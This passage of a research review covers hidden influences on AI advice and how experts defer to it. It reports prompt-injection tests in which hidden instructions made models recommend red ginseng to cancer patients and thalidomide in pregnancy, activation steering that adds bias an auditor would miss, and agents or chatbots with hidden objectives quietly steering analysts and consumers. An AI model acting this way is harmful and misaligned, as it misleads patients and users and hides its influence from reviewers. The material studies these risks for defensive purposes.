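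### Instructions that the expert cannot see

The company or hospital that runs a tool usually gives the model standing instructions, which the expert using the tool may never see. Most are harmless, such as a required format for summaries. But an operator could tell the model to favour a product or a cheaper treatment, and an intruder could add such an instruction without the operator's knowledge.

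Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, inserted hidden instructions into simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. In 102 of 108 conversations, the models made the unsafe recommendation that the instructions called for, compared with four of 108 without the instructions. In one group of scenarios, the hidden text promoted red ginseng, including to patients with cancer or bleeding, and the models recommended it in all 45 conversations.

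When the patient then asked about safety, the follow-up advice still included the unsafe recommendation in 75 of the 108 conversations. Larger models were not much more resistant in a small test with thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it to a pregnant patient in all five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. Models released since then may be more resistant.

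The ginseng result is the most relevant to commercial influence. Some weak evidence supports red ginseng, so recommending it can sound reasonable, and Lee and colleagues note that such advice is hard to distinguish from a model's normal output. They conclude that the main defence must be to keep the hidden instruction out, because filtering the answers afterwards is unreliable.

This experiment imitated an intruder, so it is only indirect evidence about what operators could do. The earlier loan experiment, which used secret instructions, is more direct evidence, and automated paired-case tests found most of the biases planted in it. An outside auditor could run the same kind of test on a finished product without seeing the operator's instructions.

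### Changes inside the running system

As a model works, it turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations. Whoever runs the model can steer it by altering these numbers, without adding any text. Developers use steering to study models and sometimes to reduce bias, but it can also introduce bias.

*Noise Out, Bias In* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, October 2026) showed that altering a model's activations can make its answers more biased. The experiments used diffusion language models, which start with a blank answer and fill it in over many passes instead of writing one word after another. The questions asked which of two people fitted a description, such as who was better suited to a job, but didn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer was that nobody could know. The main model normally chose the person from a targeted group 1.8 percentage points more often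 than the other person. When its activations were altered, the difference was 16.7 points. The alteration left the model's stored weights and the user's prompt unchanged, so an auditor who examined only those would not have found it.

The effect varied a good deal between models, and the same method added only about 4 points on a second model. The experiment used multiple-choice questions. The method also requires access to the computers that run the model, which few outsiders have. It caused detectable changes in the main model's answers. The share in which the model said it could not tell fell from 76% to 48%, and the share that were unusable rose from zero to 7.8%.

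This result is a good reason for buyers and regulators to test the live service too, rather than assume that every copy of a certified model is safe. Hashmi and colleagues suggest sending the service a fixed set of ambiguous questions, which could reveal a drop in "can't tell" answers even if the auditor doesn't know which group the interference targets. They also recommend giving the code that can alter activations the same protection as the weights.

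### Why a reviewer seldom notices

A steered answer usually makes sense in its context. Cautious treatment seems reasonable when the notes cast doubt on a patient's pain, and advice that faithfully follows a retrieved guideline will omit any warning the guideline lacks. To detect the slant, a reviewer would have to see what the model would have advised with different notes or a different guideline, which ordinary software doesn't show.

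A model's stated reasons can make its errors harder to detect. In two-thirds of the wrong choices between guidelines, the models described the two versions as equivalent or identical, which would reassure a reader who had no time to compare them. Ping and colleagues found a similar problem in written reasoning. When a user challenged a correct answer and more than 40% of the model's reasoning went into re-examining that answer, the model switched to the false claim about 77% of the time. To a reviewer, this could easily look like careful reconsideration. The correlation doesn't show that the re-examination caused the switch.

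The expert may also have introduced the bias. If a doctor mentions the diagnosis she favours and the model suggests the same one, she has little reason to be suspicious. She could ask again in a new session without mentioning it, which takes a minute and removes her own influence, but not the influence of a colleague's notes that favour a particular diagnosis.

### Proper and improper influence

One could object that these shifts show the model working as it should. Doctors want a model to take account of what they tell it, and one that ignored a new symptom would be of little use. A doctor's hunch can also be evidence. Suppose that, from the file alone, a model gives one disease a probability of 60% and another 20%. The doctor, who has examined the patient, says she suspects the second. If doctors in her position suspect the second disease five times as often in patients who have it as in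 patients who have the first, the odds move from 3 to 1 for the first disease to 5 to 3 for the second, and the model should change its answer.

However, if the doctor's suspicion comes only from the same file, it adds almost nothing, and the model should keep its answer. A model usually can't tell whether this is the case. Even when the model is right to switch, the doctor may mistake its agreement for an independent second opinion, when it largely repeats her own.

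Good experiments deal with this objection by removing legitimate reasons for the model to change its advice. Manoranjan and colleagues let the patient repeat a belief but never add a fact, so the model received no new evidence. In some conversations the patient claimed to have a disease that the researchers had made up, which no model had good reason to accept. Google's Gemma 3 27B ranked the made-up disease first in 50.0% of these conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. The clearest kind of improper influence is thus already rare in the better models, but it is still not rare for them to be swayed towards plausible wrong answers.

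They also measured how often a diagnosis changed after a neutral question, to separate steering from instability. When MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, had stated the highest confidence in a diagnosis, it dropped that diagnosis in 1.9% of conversations after a neutral question and 26.7% after a bare objection, so the objection had an effect of its own. GPT-5.6 Luna dropped 19.5% of such diagnoses after a neutral question, so some of its changes under pressure would have happened anyway.

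A model that ignored every user would get a perfect score on a test that uses only false claims. A fairer test also includes users who are right, and compares how often the model accepts good and bad corrections. Manoranjan and colleagues included patients who named the correct diagnosis, but their main figures for belief adoption cover only patients who named a wrong one. A developer who trained a model to improve on those figures alone might make it more likely to reject correct suggestions too.

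Notes with loaded wording are a harder case. A doctor who writes that a patient "insists" he is in severe pain may doubt him because she saw him walk in comfortably, which is useful information, or because she is prejudiced. A reader can't tell which from the wording alone. Asking doctors to record what they saw instead of what they concluded would help both the model and the next doctor.

Whether an operator's influence on a model's advice is proper depends largely on whether users are told about it. A hospital can reasonably tell its model to prefer the drugs in its own pharmacy, and a doctor who knows this can allow for it. If she doesn't know, she may mistake a preference based on stock for a clinical judgement, even though the advice is identical. An auditor can't distinguish these two situations by testing the model's answers, and would also have to find out what the hospital told its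 doctors.

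## Trials in which experts receive wrong or slanted advice

A flaw in a model's advice affects a patient or an applicant only if the expert accepts the advice. The main worry is automation bias, or accepting automated advice too readily. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. It also considers the plausible idea that the fluent prose of generative models makes people more inclined to defer, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

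Researchers have two ways of studying how experts respond to flawed advice. In the first, they give experts wrong advice and count how often it causes errors, which requires cases with a known right answer. In the second, the advice favours one of several defensible options. No choice then counts as a mistake, so the researchers pick the favoured option at random and check whether experts tend to choose it. The second design is a closer test of hidden bias, but the first is much more common.

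### Wrong advice in cases with a known answer

The most direct test with a generative model took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's suggestions. Half the doctors got unaltered suggestions, while the other half got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the suggestions, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

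Three physicians who didn't know which group each doctor belonged to scored the answers, giving credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and proposed next steps. Doctors who received sound advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

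These averages understate the effect of a single error, because half the cases in the second group had no error. If doctors did equally well on the unaltered cases in both groups, the second group got about 62% of the altered cases right, which is roughly 29 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 cases than without the error. The doctors still diagnosed most of the altered cases correctly, though some of them had never looked at the advice.

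The trial had no group without AI, so it couldn't show whether doctors do worse with a model that is wrong half the time than with no model. It does show that a course in critical evaluation is not enough to protect doctors from errors of this kind.

An older experiment found that wrong advice can make doctors more confident as well as less accurate. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021) describes 50 general practitioners who diagnosed skin lesions from pictures before and after seeing a verdict attributed to an AI. The experiment used fictitious verdicts and no generative model. On everyday cases, where the verdict was right, correct diagnoses rose from 73.6% to 86.8%. When the verdict was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. A hospital that rechecked only the cases its doctors were unsure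 about would have missed many of these errors.

Asking for a judgement both before and after the advice, as that experiment did, lets researchers see which answers the advice changed. In 2024, Rosbach and colleagues did this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first without and then with the help of an image-analysis program, again not a generative model. The program improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of decisions an expert replaced a correct initial estimate with the program's wrong one. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, though it seemed to make their consequences worse.

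A figure like 7% depends heavily on how often the experts had the chance to be misled, so it can look reassuringly small. Suppose an expert makes 100 decisions, and in 20 of them the expert's first answer is right and the AI's is wrong. If the expert switches to the wrong answer in seven of those 20 cases, the expert has kept the right answer in only 13, or 65%. Researchers call this share relative self-reliance. Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the expert is wrong at first and the AI is right, and is the share of them in which the expert adopts the AI's answer. Good use of advice requires both measures to be high, because an expert who always follows the AI scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, while one who never follows it scores the reverse.

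### When the results contradict the adviser

In all these experiments the experts had to spot an error from the case alone. In practice they may also find out later what happened to the patient and, hopefully, learn from it.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments with people who gave their occupation as doctor. They decided whether to treat each of 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease, and after each decision they saw whether the patient had recovered. A label, supposedly from an AI, described 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as barely sensitive, but both groups responded identically. The only "AI" output was this label, so the experiments test trust in a classification, not in a generative model's explanations.

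In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 20% of untreated ones. The drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points, so the right answer was 50 when the doctors later rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the right answer was 0.

| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled barely sensitive |
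|---|---|---|
| Useful drug: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Useful drug: rated effectiveness (right answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness (right answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, many patients labelled barely sensitive did not receive a drug that would have helped them. If the label had tracked ethnicity or income, the doctors would have been discriminating against these patients, despite having evidence against the label on their screens.

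Doctors who followed the label also saw less of the evidence that could have corrected it. In the first experiment, the average doctor treated 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and the three left untreated were too few to estimate how many recover without the drug. Similarly, a bank that never lends to a certain type of applicant can't learn how many would repay. Both ratings for the highly sensitive group are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, so many doctors may simply have reported that figure.

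Only part of this is automation bias. People tend to overrate a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, as Vinas and colleagues had already found in members of the public. The effect of the label is the difference between the two columns, about 19 points for the useful drug and 20 for the useless one. The experiments also did not include labels attributed to a human colleague or a laboratory test, which might have had just as much influence. Deferring to a classification is fairly sensible when the disease is unfamiliar and nobody has said that the system is untested, though this justifies relying on it for the first few patients more than it justifies the ratings the doctors gave after seeing all 60.

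A November 2026 experiment on heart sounds suggests that doctors also fail to notice when AI advice becomes less accurate. The researchers gave 48 physicians AI advice and lowered its accuracy in steps from 90% to zero, and few of the physicians noticed. Because the researchers set the accuracy themselves, the study concerns trust in an AI's verdict, not the persuasiveness of a generative model's text. The finding matters because a hospital might hope that its doctors would report the problem if an update made the advice worse.

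Some of those physicians had to record their own judgement before seeing the advice. Vinas and colleagues mention this order as an alternative to the usual one, in which the advice comes first. It should make the expert examine the case properly and provide a judgement to compare with the advice. In the heart-sound experiment, though, the group that judged first did no better, apparently because physicians could still change their judgement after seeing the advice.

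### How much experience protects

In the best-known evidence on whether experience protects experts from wrong advice, very experienced radiologists did better than inexperienced ones but still got most of the misleading cases wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

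Experts who know a subject deeply may also have less to gain from advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that suggestions from generative models helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but made no difference for specialists. Biased responses removed much of the benefit, and having the models reason further did not restore it. The doctors who gain most from such a tool may therefore be the least able to tell when its advice is misleading.

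Expertise can also change how people work with an agent. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using the same agent on a data-science test that a large US company gives job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the problem into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less of the test. The sample was small and participants chose how much to delegate, so these results can only suggest what effect delegation or expertise has. They also point to a problem for employers, because the more careful workers would look less productive.

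All this concerns errors that an expert could in principle recognise. Experience might be less useful against advice that is not wrong at all.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) reports the clearest test of such advice. Anthropic, which makes the agent used in the experiment, published the paper in October. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, carried out an analysis with Claude Code, an agent running the generative model Claude Opus 4.8. The analysis was for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. About 40% of members had signed up, and the board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it. The board would extend the service if it raised productivity by roughly 3% to 4%.

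The board had not defined productivity. To reach an estimate, the analysts had to settle how to define it and answer three other questions. Each of these four questions had two reasonable answers. The table lists the answers and how often the analysts followed the agent. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) takes the answers from Anthropic's description of the trial. The rates come from a Chinese press report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026).

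| Decision | Options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Every farm equally, or by production | 90% |
| How to compare them | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms, or levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms, or the whole membership | 81% |

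For each analyst and each decision, a virtual coin flip that the analysts did not know about determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to raise the decision when the analysis reached it and to make the strongest honest case for that option. It was not allowed to invent data or conceal unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the data clearly went against it.

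Across the four decisions, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, the expected figure would have been 50%, because a coin flip determined which option it favoured, regardless of the options' merits or the analysts' own preferences. About 86% of analysts chose a given option when the agent favoured it, and about 14% did when it favoured the other, a difference of 72 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 60 to 83 points, so even the low end is a very large effect.

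The agent had so much influence mostly because it stated its preference first, when many analysts probably had no opinion. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of the trial, reports that the agent did this before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Cornelißen compares this to anchoring, in which the first figure mentioned in a discussion tends to pull later estimates towards it.

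In 38 cases, the analyst had expressed a preference before the agent did. These analysts changed their preference 60% of the time if the agent disagreed and 6% of the time if it agreed. One analyst read the background material for more than 40 minutes and wrote a detailed plan, then accepted the agent's changes to two of its decisions. The 60% figure is based on only about half of these cases, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. But it is consistent with the heart-sound result, where forming a view first also gave limited protection.

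The direct effect on the final recommendation was weaker. A fifth coin flip decided whether the agent favoured extending the service or discontinuing it. Extension was recommended by 54% of analysts when the agent favoured it and 36% when the agent opposed it. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069. A gap this large would turn up about 7% of the time if the agent's preference made no difference, which misses the conventional 5% threshold. But the trial was too small to show that there was no effect. By the sample-size formula used earlier for loan approvals, a trial would need about 116 analysts in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap between 36% and 54%, and this one had about 25.

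There is good reason to expect a smaller effect here, because by this stage the analyst has an estimate and the board's threshold more or less determines the answer. The earlier decisions could each move the estimate by several points, so an analyst might get 5% with one definition of productivity and 2% with the other. In an unplanned analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The 82% is a rough figure because there were so few recommendations, but the mechanism is plausible. Whoever sets an agent's preferences on technical questions may not need to influence the conclusion directly.

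### What the analysts remembered

After the task, the analysts explained each choice in a questionnaire without access to their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. In their explanations, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to Cornelißen, none suspected that the agent's preferences had been assigned.

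Press reports overstated this by making it sound like mind control. The questionnaire asked the analysts why they had picked one option over the other, not where they had got the idea, and a sound argument for measuring yield per hectare is just as good if it came from a machine. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along. For a reviewer, the result is much the same as an unverbalised bias in a model.

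The analysts' confidence didn't show who had followed the agent either. On a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (would stake their professional reputation), those who had followed it on every decision averaged 71 and those who had departed from it at least once averaged 73. Another Chinese report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), adds that neither experience, education nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. This doesn't contradict the mammogram experiment, because a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference between junior and senior analysts. Another possible explanation is that experience helps people recognise errors but does much less when there are none.

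Each analyst's choice can be defended on its own, since both options were reasonable, the agent gave honest reasons, and a busy person with no strong view may sensibly take a competent colleague's suggestion. But if the cooperative's board wanted an independent judgement on what productivity should mean for its members, it mostly got the result of a coin flip presented as an analyst's judgement. Turner makes the related point that an analysis can be correct in every calculation and still depend on judgement calls its author hardly thought about.

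The trial also provides the best argument for using the agent anyway. Eleven other analysts did the same task without AI. Reviewers who didn't know which analysts had used AI found severe faults in the method or code of six of these 11 analyses, compared with three of the 50 done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The gap in faults is wide, but the comparison is not fair because, according to 新智元, the 11 had chosen to work without AI, and they may have differed in other ways. A manager who counted mistakes would conclude, probably correctly, that the agent improved the work, but could not tell from that count that it had also settled most of the judgement calls.

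The trial's design makes it hard to say how strong the effect would be in ordinary use. Herdağdelen and colleagues told the agent to argue for one side, and a model with a mild preference might have mentioned both. They also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 analysts had started, though this matters less given the size of the main effect. Agents do have preferences of their own, however. Cornelißen reports that, without any instruction, the agent settled on the same five options in 91% of runs. The coin flips pushed different analysts in different directions, so their influence cancelled out over the group, but an agent's own preferences would push every analyst the same way. A board that commissioned five separate analyses might then mistake their agreement for confirmation.

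### Biased recommendations about people

The analysts' choices concerned farms and statistics. People might be more careful with a recommendation that favours one race over another, since most know to look out for racial bias.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose whom to interview for 16 occupations. The researchers varied how strongly simulated language-model recommendations favoured candidates of one race. Participants who received no recommendations, or unbiased ones, chose white and non-white candidates at about equal rates. Those who received biased recommendations tended to choose whichever group the recommendations favoured, in up to 90% of choices when the bias was severe.

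The participants were recruited online, were not professional recruiters, and had nothing to lose from a bad choice. The severe bias was also much cruder than any found in paired-case tests of current models. An adviser that favours one group by 3 to 5 percentage points would mostly agree with an unbiased one, so a recruiter would have even less reason to object to it. It is unknown whether recruiters would pass all of such a small bias on to candidates, because detecting it would take an experiment with thousands of decisions.

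People can also still think well of an adviser that steers them badly. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 members of the public consulted chatbots about decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some of the chatbots had a hidden objective of promoting an option that was worse for the user. In the financial decisions, they shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points. Among people who consulted a chatbot about these decisions, 97.5% called the neutral one helpful, compared with 86.8% for one with a hidden objective and 78.9% for one that also used established techniques of influence. Satisfaction surveys would therefore be a poor way to detect a biased product, although a company with many users might notice a gap as large as the one for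 the chatbot that used those techniques.

The main contrary evidence comes from a trial in which Goh and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US doctors a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. The patient was a white man for half the doctors and a Black woman for the rest. The doctors answered questions about risk, triage and treatment, then saw recommendations from GPT-4 and could change their answers. The share of answers that agreed with clinical guidelines rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. These gains were about equal, so the advice added no racial or gender bias.

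This benefit is larger than the loss that Qazi and colleagues measured in their trial. But the recommendations were good, so the experiment did not test how the doctors would have responded to biased ones. It also had no group that took a second look without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the case. The result is best read as evidence that consulting a generative model does not by itself introduce a demographic bias. A hospital that has checked its model's advice with paired cases has some reason to expect the advice to help its doctors.

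Experts also seem to take the source of a suggestion into account. In an experiment reported in *PNAS Nexus*, experts reviewing proposed grades corrected them differently when told that an AI had proposed them. This complicates the studies in which advice was labelled as AI but did not come from one, such as those with the mammograms and the imaginary patients. Those studies measure how doctors responded to the label "AI" at the time, and that response may change as people gain experience with good and bad products.

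### From the experiment to the workplace

The proportion of wrong advice in these trials is far higher than any hospital would tolerate. The researchers made half of the suggestions wrong in the Pakistani trial and 30% of those after the trust-building phase in the mammogram experiment. They needed this many errors because a trial with 44 doctors and one error in every 50 cases would measure almost nothing. It is unclear which way this distorts the results. Doctors who meet many errors may become suspicious and catch more of them than they would in practice, where errors are rarer and so easier to miss. But deferring to an adviser that is almost always right is usually correct, and a doctor who often overruled it would harm more patients than one who never did.

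A model's advice can improve average results even if doctors rarely catch its errors. As a rough example, suppose the advice is wrong for 20 patients in 1,000, and each wrong suggestion has the effect estimated above from the Pakistani trial. The wrong advice then causes about six additional wrong diagnoses. If sound advice corrects just seven diagnoses among the other 980 patients, the hospital's overall accuracy still improves. But a hidden bias concentrates the errors in certain kinds of patients. If all 20 patients belong to a group that makes up 40 of the 1,000, the model causes a wrong diagnosis for about one in seven patients in that group.

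The cases were simpler than real ones. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, any of which could reveal that the advice was wrong. The analysts in Anthropic's trial knew their methods but were new to farming, and an agricultural economist might have started with a firm idea of how to measure productivity. Real work also adds pressures to agree with the model, such as long shifts, colleagues who use the same model, and the prospect of having to justify overruling it. Most of the trials also left out the explanations, citations and warnings that developers add to help reviewers.

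The stakes in these experiments were also lower than in real practice. Nobody could harm a patient, and someone who treats imaginary people for an online survey may not try as hard as a doctor with a real patient. Yet radiologists also missed many of the cancers that researchers had added to their normal workload, so people can miss things even when the stakes are high. High stakes are even less likely to help people notice a slanted choice between two defensible options, since a conscientious analyst who checked every line of the agent's code would have found nothing wrong with it.

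The trials are also small and mostly last a single session. The larger effects are too big to be chance, but the samples are poorly suited to showing who is most at risk. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* describes the evidence as limited and mixed even on whether access to a language model improves doctors' accuracy in realistic settings. A doctor who uses the same tool for a year might learn which kinds of case it handles badly, but only if she finds out when it was wrong. If the tool favors one of two acceptable treatments, later results will not reveal that to her.

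## Trials of aids meant to help reviewers catch errors

Developers often attach an explanation, a list of sources or a confidence rating to a model's advice so that an expert can check it. A hospital can also have its doctors judge each case before they see the advice. Trials with doctors have tested all of these measures. Several raised average accuracy, but the evidence that they help an expert reject bad advice is much weaker.

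### Explanations

An explanation should help experts catch errors because it gives them something to check. If a model diagnosed pneumonia from the wrong part of an X-ray, a doctor who can see which part it used has a reason to ignore the diagnosis.

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps of the X-ray areas that most influenced a model helped clinicians catch its errors. The model was an image model, not a generative one, and the participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They diagnosed up to nine patients with acute respiratory failure: two alone, six with the model's ratings of the possible diagnoses, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague who was always right. For three of the six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model, for example towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians saw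 the heatmaps as well as the model's ratings.

According to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*, the clinicians diagnosed correctly about 73% of the time when working alone. The sound model raised this to 75.9%, or 77.5% with heatmaps. The biased model lowered it to 61.7%, and heatmaps raised that only slightly. Correct treatment choices fell from 70.3% to 55.1% with the biased model, whether or not the clinicians saw heatmaps.

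The heatmaps did contain a clue to the AI's bias, since they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But a heatmap only marks a region, and the clinician has to work out what is there and why it shouldn't count. Radiologists might have done better, but the study included none.

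A language model can put its explanation into words, which ought to make it easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Compared with no AI, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. The plain diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but both of those gains could be due to chance.

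Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors, but their figures for wrong advice don't fit that conclusion well. When the model was wrong, radiologists gave its diagnosis in 30.4% of cases if they saw its reasoning. If they saw the plain diagnosis, they did so in 25.0% or 30.6% of cases, depending on whether the brief accompanying text was correct. The gain more likely came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75%), since the radiologists nearly always followed it when it was right.

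The ranked list gave the worst results when the advice was wrong. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases. Doctors may take the five listed diseases for a complete set of possibilities and stop considering others. But GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so a few unusual cases could have produced much of the difference between formats.

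Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, had 153 primary care doctors diagnose skin diseases from photographs. An image model supplied a diagnosis, and for some doctors a version of GPT-4 explained it in words. Wrong advice had almost no effect on the doctors' accuracy, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes the doctors as resilient to incorrect explanations.

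That may be too generous, because the doctors may have had few right answers for wrong advice to change. Without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases. If the same rate held for the cases with wrong advice, all 153 doctors together would have given about 44 right answers in those cases without AI. In a separate, easier task, 623 members of the public had far more right answers that wrong advice could change, and the effect on them was clear. Explanations in words raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. A prediction with no explanation raised it by 8.6 points when right and lowered it by 14.6 points when wrong.

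*AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in decisions about tutoring, where written reasoning made people more likely to accept good suggestions but less likely to reject bad ones. The most encouraging result is in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), where 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explanations than with an image model's predictions alone. Specialists can probably compare an explanation with the image most easily when it uses their own terms.

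Explanations seem a poor defence against hidden bias in particular. Jabbour's heatmaps highlighted the fault but helped little. When a language model's stated reasons leave out the real factor, as they did in the loan applications, the reader doesn't even get that clue.

### Citations

A citation gives reviewers a firmer basis for checking a model's advice than an explanation does, because the source exists whether or not the model is right. A doctor, for example, can read the cited guideline and decide whether it supports the advice.

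Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how doctors use citations. They built an assistant called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook before answering. For the trial it ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited. After judging whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, they kept or changed their own. The invitation didn't mention that CORA would sometimes be wrong.

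Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones.

These totals don't show how well the physicians told good advice from bad, because in 473 of the decisions they and CORA were both right from the start. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can tell from such a case whether the person relied on the AI. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance leave these cases out:

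- In 171 decisions the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. The physician adopted CORA's answer in 110 of them, so relative AI reliance was 110/171, or 64.3%.
- In 48 decisions the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of them, so relative self-reliance was 31/48, or 64.6%.

If these physicians had trusted CORA blindly, the second figure would have been zero, so they were using some judgement. Of the 23 spoiled answers, 17 came from the 48 decisions. In the other six, the physician dropped a right answer that CORA had agreed with, perhaps by mistake or after misreading a passage.

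Both measures changed sharply depending on whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| First answers | Did a citation seem to support CORA? | Decisions | Physician ended with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Yes | 121 | 93 (76.9%) |
| Physician wrong, CORA right | No | 50 | 17 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Yes | 23 | 8 (34.8%) |
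| Physician right, CORA wrong | No | 25 | 23 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support the advice, physicians adopted correct advice more than twice as often, but their resistance to wrong advice fell from 92.0% to 34.8%. In 15 of 23 decisions, they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one that looked well sourced.

It was still reasonable to trust such citations. In the decisions covered by the table, CORA was right 84% of the time when a citation seemed to support its answer (121 of 144) and 67% of the time when none did (50 of 75). Where a citation seemed supportive, the physicians changed 93 answers from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong. They would even have scored higher by accepting every answer CORA gave, since it was right in 87.5% of all decisions, but they would then have caught none of its errors, which is the purpose of having a reviewer.

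The trial doesn't prove that the citations caused the errors, because Chanda and colleagues recorded whether physicians thought a citation was supportive rather than assigning supportive citations at random. A physician who was unsure of an answer might have been more inclined both to see the passage as supportive and to switch, even if the passage made little difference. Questions on which a wrong answer looked well supported may also have been harder. The 34.8% comes from only 23 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so it is unclear whether the citations did more good than harm. A second look alone might also have corrected some errors, but no group took one without CORA.

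The physicians also checked sources more thoroughly than most would at work. They had to judge every passage, with the relevant sentences already highlighted, and the researchers hid the guidelines' names so that reputation wouldn't sway them. A busy doctor may see a respected guideline in a footnote and never open it. Chanda and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which even random citations raised people's stated trust in an answer.

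All of CORA's errors were wrong answers to questions with one right answer, so no passage could truly have supported them. Biased advice is harder to catch because the citation can be good. For example, a model could steer some patients towards surgery and similar patients towards surveillance while citing a sound guideline every time.

### Warning lights from other models

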